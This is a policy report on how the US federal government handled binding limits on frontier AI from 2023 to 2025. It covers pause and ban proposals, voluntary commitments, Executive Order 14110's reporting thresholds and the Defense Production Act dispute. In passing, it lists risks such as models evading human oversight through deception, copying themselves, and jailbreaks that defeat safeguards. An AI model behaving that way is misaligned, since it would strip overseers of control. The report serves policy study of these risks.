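# The United States Federal Government's Stance on Binding AI Limits, 2023 to 2025

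## What binding limits, tripwire halts and superintelligence bans are

Between 2023 and 2025 the US federal government changed course on whether to put legal limits on the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 it collected voluntary promises from those companies and then ordered the largest developers to report on their work. In 2025 a new administration revoked the reporting order and rejected international governance of AI. Meanwhile, researchers and campaigners outside government were asking for much more than reports. Some wanted an agreement to stop AI development when a danger sign appears, and others wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Whether Washington would have accepted either proposal depends on what it would have had to give up, which differs greatly between the two.

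Both concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sorts the dangers into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and malfunction, which ranges from ordinary bias to humans losing control of an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely the worst cases are and how soon they might come, which explains much of the argument over which kind of limit to adopt.

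### From pledge to ban

A government can ask more or less of a developer. From weakest to strongest, the steps are these:

1. A pledge. The company makes a public promise, as sixteen companies did at Seoul in May 2024, and faces no penalty of its own for breaking it.
2. A reporting duty. The company must tell the government what it is building. The 2023 executive order created such a duty for the largest models.
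3. A testing duty. The company must test its model for dangerous behavior, or let outsiders do so, but a bad result does not by itself stop anything.
4. A license before release. The company may not put the model on the market until an authority approves it. Some proposals would require the license earlier, before training starts.
5. A tripwire halt. The company must stop training or releasing AI once a condition agreed in advance comes true, for example that a model shows a particular dangerous capability.
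6. A ban. Nobody may build the technology at all until stated conditions for lifting the ban hold.

Any rule of this kind needs a way to define which models it covers, and most drafters use the computing power spent on training. This is measured in operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A compute threshold is the total number of training operations above which a rule applies. The 2023 order set it at 10²⁶ operations. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Computing power is a useful measure because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and because inspectors can count the physical chips.

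A compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better algorithms have each year cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's number. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take roughly 10²⁴ in four years, and an unrevised threshold would no longer cover it.

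The six steps rank what a developer has to do, but they don't show whether anyone can enforce it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every company policy it studied named capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Some companies have also promised to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Such a promise resembles a tripwire halt, but legally it is only a pledge. A binding limit is a rule that the government has the legal authority to enforce with penalties.

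### Who can bind a developer, and who can undo it

An executive order is the quickest route, since it takes only the president's signature. But Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president who wants to command private AI companies will therefore usually look for an existing statute to base the order on. A later president can revoke the order just as quickly.

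Agencies can also write regulations with the force of law if Congress has given them the power. A binding license requirement would be one such regulation. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), the agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Repealing a rule generally takes the same steps, and a court can require the agency to give good reasons and to consider people who relied on the old rule.

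This makes a regulation harder to undo than an executive order, though not as hard as it looks. An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*, Congress can also overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that even an unlawful change may have had its effect before a judge rules on it, for instance by giving companies longer to comply.

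A statute is the firmest of the four. Both houses of Congress must pass it, with the president's signature or over a veto, and only another statute can repeal it.

Treaties are unusual because they are much harder to enter than to leave. The president's negotiators agree on a text with other countries, two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and the president then ratifies. Many treaties also need a separate act of Congress before American courts can enforce them. The Constitution does not mention withdrawal, and *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) shows that presidents came to withdraw routinely on their own during the twentieth century. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding who holds the power to withdraw. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress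 may not even require advance notice of a withdrawal.

An AI treaty would be the hardest of these instruments to obtain but among the easier ones for a president to leave. Any law Congress had passed to carry it out would normally remain in force until Congress repealed it. A president can also make agreements with other governments without Senate approval, some binding and some not. A president who had the authority to make such an agreement alone can generally end it alone.

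### A tripwire halt: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The word "tripwire" comes from proposals known as if-then commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of a tripwire that is crossed when a model can advise a would-be attacker well enough to offer a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user could not extract the advice, and must protect the model's files from theft by terrorists. A developer who cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

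The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would turn this idea into an obligation between states. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed it in TIME in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues worked out the provisions the following year. They want the treaty to include the United States and China and, ideally, to cover military as well as civilian models.

The trigger has two stages. First, a model whose training exceeds a compute threshold comes under supervision. Public testers then examine it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The halt begins if they conclude that it poses an "unacceptable risk" through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.

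Under the treaty, AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, would judge the models and would set and revise the compute threshold. By early 2025, the American and British institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institutes would have no enforcement powers, so each government would have to make sure that development of the offending model paused. The version in TIME was broader, with governments halting "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control.

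The weak point is the word "unacceptable". The TIME article suggested letting a general model go ahead if its developer could show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, which it called the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Nobody knew how to measure an AI model's risk that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute had itself warned that its tests could not certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti on the opposite problem, that a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. An institute might therefore have to stop a very expensive project on disputed evidence. Karnofsky would leave a buffer, so that the duty takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near. That helps with safety, but it would also trigger the duty more often for harmless models.

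### A ban: the Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control and there is "strong public buy-in". The current version of the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) puts the number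 of signers in late 2025 at about 68,000.

The signers disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also used the word "ban" in its headline. Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition would work like a strict safety requirement if scientists reached a consensus in, say, three years, but would be permanent if they never did.

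The two conditions therefore matter a great deal, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether they had been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a real agreement might handle the first condition. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but they would first have to agree on what to ask it. A council worried about extinction and a government worried about unemployment could look at the same research and disagree about whether the danger had passed. Earlier treaties offer little guidance, since none of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, lists criteria for ending it. Finke proposes limiting AI development for five years while a new organization works out the conditions, and letting a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary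 circumstances.

Public buy-in is even vaguer. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A later poll might show the reverse, but the statement doesn't specify whether a poll would be enough or whether the public would have to vote.

### What a government has to accept today

An enforceable ban on superintelligence would demand far more of a government than a one-sentence appeal does, because it would have to stop the work that leads to superintelligence before one exists. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to show what that involves. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end AI chips,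 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also outlaw some research into better algorithms.

These limits would have applied to ordinary commercial work from the first day. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, used about four and five times the permitted maximum of training compute, respectively. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and some useful AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

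By comparison, the tripwire treaty in the TIME article would have halted no AI of late 2024, all of which the article judged to be far below the danger level. Karnofsky sees this approach as a possible compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever come. The doubters can sign because they expect the treaty to require little beyond the tests. The South China Morning Post's *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a 2025 opinion article, makes the same case to governments that cannot agree on when human-level AI will arrive.

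Even before any halt, the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe would bring audits of security and management, requirements for cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use, and possibly foreign inspectors. It would also commit a government in advance to stopping its own companies based on a testing institute's judgment. A government that objects to outside supervision in principle would dislike all of this even if it were sure that the tripwire would never be triggered.

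Supporters of a ban reply that this saving is not real. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to pause later may take effect too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police how people run it as well as control training. Meanwhile, the chips spread and become harder to track. The choice between a tripwire halt and a ban depends largely on whether one believes the tripwire would trigger in time.

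### Five questions for any limit

Asking who is bound, what triggers a measure, what follows, who decides, and who can undo it gives a better idea of what the measure does than its label. A "commitment" may bind nobody, and a "ban" may include conditions for lifting it.

Under a hypothetical law, Congress requires every company that trains a model in the United States with more than 10²⁶ operations to let a federal laboratory test the model once a month. If the laboratory finds that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, the company must stop training within a day or face heavy fines. It can't resume until the laboratory accepts a remedy.

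The law binds the few companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not smaller developers or those abroad. Crossing that threshold only triggers testing. The nerve agent finding triggers the halt, which applies to that one model, so the company may go on selling its older ones. The laboratory decides, so it matters who appoints its director. Only Congress can undo the law, by passing another.

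If a president puts the same text into an executive order, relying on an older statute, the first four answers stay the same, but the next president can cancel the order on the first day in office. A company that adopts the text as its own policy binds only itself, judges its own test results and can drop the policy whenever it likes.

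## The voluntary commitments of 2023

In the spring of 2023 the federal government came under pressure to do much more than obtain voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, and the institute had counted 27,565 signatures by May 5.

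The proposed pause was closer to a short ban than to a halt triggered by a dangerous capability, since it would have begun at once whether or not anyone had found one. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

### What officials said about pausing

The White House neither accepted nor rejected the idea. On March 30 a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signers wanted. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). The reporter then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium and expected everyone on Earth to die without one. Jean-Pierre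 laughed at the reporter's delivery and referred again to the process. Fox News also asked the National Security Council about a moratorium and had received no comment after more than 24 hours (*White House responds to concerns about AI development*).

Two Pentagon officials were blunter. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, who told a conference on May 3 that he personally opposed a six-month pause, saying "guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". Craig Martell, the chief digital and AI officer, said the United States would lose its lead if it stopped for six months. Martell also said he was "scared to death" of generative AI because he feared people would trust its answers too much. A pause in training bigger models would have done little about that, since the models already on sale gave unreliable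 answers.

Sherman's point about adversaries counts against a halt that binds only American labs, but less against a treaty that also binds China, provided that each side can check the other's compliance. However, Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reports that he also suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible. Neither man was setting policy for the White House, but no official is on record that spring as arguing for a halt.

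On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to discuss openness about AI systems, ways of checking that the systems are safe, and protection against attackers (White House, 2023). President Biden stopped by the meeting. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* quotes him telling the executives that AI "has enormous potential and enormous danger" and asking them to educate the government about what would protect society. The executives promised to continue the discussions.

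On a White House press call the evening before (*Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023), a reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official replied that the companies had "an important responsibility" and that the meeting would be about how they would fulfill their pledges, and nobody on the call asked about a pause.

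By July the administration could better explain what it wanted. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, compared regulation to the brakes on a car, saying that good rules let a driver go faster, in an interview reported in Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023). On this view, safety measures help the country win the race, which leaves little room for measures meant to stop development.

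### The eight commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their promises at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, and Apple in July 2024. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Red-team new models before major public releases, using the company's own staff and outside experts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to bring out dangerous behavior. The tests should look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at control of physical systems, at whether a model can copy itself, and at social harms such as bias.
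2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and with governments.
3. Guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar methods that let people recognize AI-generated sound and images.
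6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests.
7. Carry out research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises to test and to report come closest to a safety limit. The introduction to the list refers to a "duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, but explains that this "means testing" the products and publishing the results. None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing. A developer that found its model could help a terrorist make a pathogen would meet its commitments by testing the model and reporting the tests, and it could omit anything that would be irresponsible to disclose.

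The testing promise is also tied to public release, so a company could train a much stronger model and use it internally for a year without red-teaming it, although it would still have to guard the weights. The signers of the pause letter had worried about training itself. The last commitment is to build more frontier AI for good causes, which is the opposite of a pause.

### Which models, and for how long

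Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause restricts it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls this explicit focus on frontier models notable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that the promises applied only to the next generation of models, so everything already on sale was exempt.

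The commitments cover almost exactly the same models as the pause letter. The letter's signers wanted labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the White House got labs to promise to test such models before releasing them. Neither document defines "more powerful" or gives a compute threshold or agreed benchmark, so each company would have to judge for itself whether a new model was covered.

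The July wording would have had almost no effect on the companies that joined in September. Adobe or Salesforce could have kept releasing models that were never in scope because they never overtook OpenAI's. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore covers any model more powerful than the company's own best one. It is looser in other respects. Companies need to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and testing must be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts.

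Under the same clause in both versions, companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". If no such regulations ever come into force, the commitments have no end date. However, the clause records only an intention, which a company may change.

### Could anyone enforce them?

On the day of the signing, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than the pledge and supported a licensing regime for highly capable models, an idea also being discussed in the Senate at the time.

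Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against a company that broke its voluntary commitments. The FTC can pursue businesses for deceiving consumers, and it has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. The agency judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary person, so vague wording is only a partial defense. According to the commentary, the promises to test models and report their limits are specific enough for the FTC to act on.

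The argument is sound but limited, because the FTC would be punishing a false statement. A company that falsely claimed to have tested for bioweapons risk could face enforcement, but one that tested, found a serious danger, disclosed it and released the model anyway would not have deceived anyone.

### What the companies did

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signers. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, and gave a point only where those documents showed the company had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and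 the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Model-weight security had the lowest average, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores in the paper are consistent with 17%.) Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but this is inflated because companies that generate no audio or images passed by default. The eight that do averaged 84%.

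The indicators on testing matter most for a tripwire halt. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the federal AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A company that scored zero may still have acted, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an undisclosed action scores the same as no action. They also acknowledge that the companies had never promised to publish their evidence, apart from the reports on new models. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because a full description of the defenses could help a thief. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cutoff. But the scoring was lenient about contradictions. Meta earned the point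 for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. A White House official told reporters at the time that some commitments would change company practice, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Others required nothing extra. For example, all sixteen companies report what their models can do, which they need to do to sell them.

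### Speed, and nobody checking

The best argument for the pledges is their speed. Companies signed them in July, four months after the pause letter, and Congress did not have to vote. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review one year later, called the pledges a good first step for this reason. They also valued the flexibility, which let policymakers observe a trial version of a rule before writing a binding one. This was useful in 2023 because nobody knew how to test a frontier model well. The commitments describe safety evaluation as an open area of science, and a law requiring a particular test might have become outdated.

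Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, so outsiders had to find out for themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the language on rewards for finding flaws was so vague that a program could arguably comply while excluding many problems with models. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

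As an easy remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each commitment. That would have kept nearly all the speed of the voluntary approach. But the companies would still have been describing their own conduct, and Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

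### Five questions for the pledges

The commitments are not legally binding and cover only the sixteen companies that made them, whereas the pause letter's proposal covered "all key actors". A new, more powerful model triggers tests and a public report, but the commitments set no condition under which training or release must stop. The company decides whether the model is in scope and what the test results mean, and it can abandon the commitments unilaterally. A new president has less to undo than with an executive order, because the commitments never rested on one, and Wang and colleagues note that they remained in place after the 2023 order was revoked.

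The White House's July document described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", with an executive order in preparation and bipartisan legislation to come.

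In 2023, the government accepted binding limits in principle. It also asked for many of the tests that a tripwire halt would need, including tests of whether models could copy themselves or help with weapons, so it is at least conceivable that it would have considered such a halt. But it did not ask any company to act on a bad result, and the only officials who directly addressed a six-month pause, a far smaller step than a ban on superintelligence, opposed it.

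## The 2023 executive order and its reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the second group of companies joined the voluntary commitments. Most of it directed federal agencies on matters that had little to do with frontier models, such as easing visas for AI researchers, guarding against discrimination and managing their own use of AI. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 136 separate deliverables and ranked it the third-longest executive order in American history. The part that bound frontier developers, section 4.2, takes up about two of the 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

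The voluntary commitments had depended on the companies' goodwill. Section 4.2 instead relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense and provides criminal penalties for violations.

### What made a model "dual-use"

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be large (at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights), trained on broad data and useful for many purposes. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a danger:

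- The model makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The White House listed the last example, along with nerve agents and hacking, as a reason for the government to watch a model, although many people in Washington still regarded it as science fiction in 2023. The same fear is behind most proposals to ban superintelligence.

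Safeguards did not affect whether a model was covered. A company could train its chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens, but the model would still meet the definition if it had the underlying knowledge. This was sensible, since users regularly find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

### What companies had to report

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. A company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

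- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-copying. Twenty state attorneys general, whose letter Chilson quotes, read the section as also requiring companies to run tests based on federal rules. The text is less clear, because it requires results without expressly requiring tests.

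The timing was a bigger change. Section 4.2 required companies to report training while they were still planning it, even if they never meant to release the model, whereas the red-teaming pledge applied only to models intended for public release.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order required the Commerce Department to propose a separate rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks.

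### The thresholds in days and chips

Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a substitute. Until Commerce set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

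Dividing the model threshold by the cluster's speed shows how the two fit together:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. At 40% of that maximum, the same training takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could therefore train a reportable model in about a month.

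The same cluster could train a biological model to the lower threshold for such models in 17 minutes at full speed, or 42 minutes at 40% of full speed. In practice, a laboratory could train such a model over days or weeks on a far smaller cluster that it didn't have to report.

The number of chips in such a cluster depends on how one counts operations. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations a second, which works out to about 50,500 chips. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without it the H100 runs about half as fast, and the cluster needs about 101,000 chips. The order didn't specify which speed to use. Commerce's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) counted operations without sparsity, so only the larger cluster would have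 qualified.

A developer with half as many chips could still train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. It would have to report the model but not the cluster.

### Which models crossed the line

The model threshold was well above the training compute of any model on the market in 2023. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from company disclosures and model performance.

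| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 500% |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. xAI released it in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no company publicly released a general model above the threshold while the order was in force.

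The reporting duty covered planned training, so it could apply before a model was finished. A run the size of Grok-3's takes weeks or months, so much of it probably happened before the revocation, and xAI would have had to report it. The Commerce Department estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the 2023 protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had already used six times the training compute set as the order's reporting threshold for biological models, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

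In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator using that threshold would have had to examine many more models each year or keep raising it. The regulator might also have examined the wrong models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite using a record amount of training compute, was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This matters little if developers only have to file a report. But if crossing the threshold could stop a project, the developer of a larger model could reasonably complain that a similarly capable rival was exempt.

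### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase the production of goods. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and control the distribution of goods, and Title III lets it pay for extra production capacity. Title VII lets the government demand information, reports and records that the president considers necessary to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defense. Section 4.2 of the executive order cited the Act without naming a provision, and Commerce later relied on the Title VII power to demand information.

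AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) describes a campaign against the order by the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists in January 2024, days before the first major deadlines. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records a March hearing at which the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited the twenty attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote production but not act as gatekeeper for a new technology.

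Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the legal case at the same hearing. He argued that the order produced no AI for the military and, if anything, discouraged companies from building it. He also argued that only Congress may make law, and that it was then considering dozens of AI bills. He said the Act is for emergencies, whereas AI had developed over decades and the United States was ahead. He accepted that many of the order's other instructions were lawful, particularly those on the government's own use of AI.

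The argument about emergencies is the weakest. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief that also criticizes the order, quotes the Act's purpose of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Chilson himself notes that the government commonly uses the information power to assess industry, which requires no crisis. The argument about Congress also depends on what the Act means, since a president using a power that Congress delegated is not making law alone.

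Whether the rule fit the purpose of the Defense Production Act is a harder question. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software would need to build the new models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Commerce said the government also had to prepare for enemies who used similar models to develop weapons. The Act's broad definition of national defense helped this argument. Nicastro (2024) told a House committee that Congress had widened the definition over the years, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

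Mehra found this unconvincing. She granted that the information power is broad, but argued that the president may use it only to serve the Act's purposes, and that the order instead addressed general social harms. She cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision in which the court looked for a clear "nexus" between an executive order and the goals of its statute. Yet she thought courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security weaknesses as a defense against foreign adversaries. Such an order could have included much of what section 4.2 required, so she objected partly to Biden's reasons and partly to the breadth of his demands.

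The government had a respectable case for using the Defense Production Act to require reports on cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker one for using it as a permanent system of AI regulation. The order's revocation ended the dispute before any court had ruled.

In February 2026 the Trump administration's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he might invoke the same law, the Defense Production Act, to obtain its model Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that Hegseth probably meant the power to compel under Title I, a stronger part of the Act than the one behind Biden's reporting rule, and points out that Republicans had called that milder rule "overreach".

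The Defense Production Act is not a good basis for halting AI development. A president might try to use the Act's power over the distribution of goods and services to direct computing capacity away from a dangerous training run. But the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, and a court would ask how stopping production served a law written to secure production. Biden's order did not try to use the Act this way.

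### A survey, and a rule that Commerce never finished

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. So the government collected reports, but it has not published them.

On September 11, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the one-time survey a regular requirement. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

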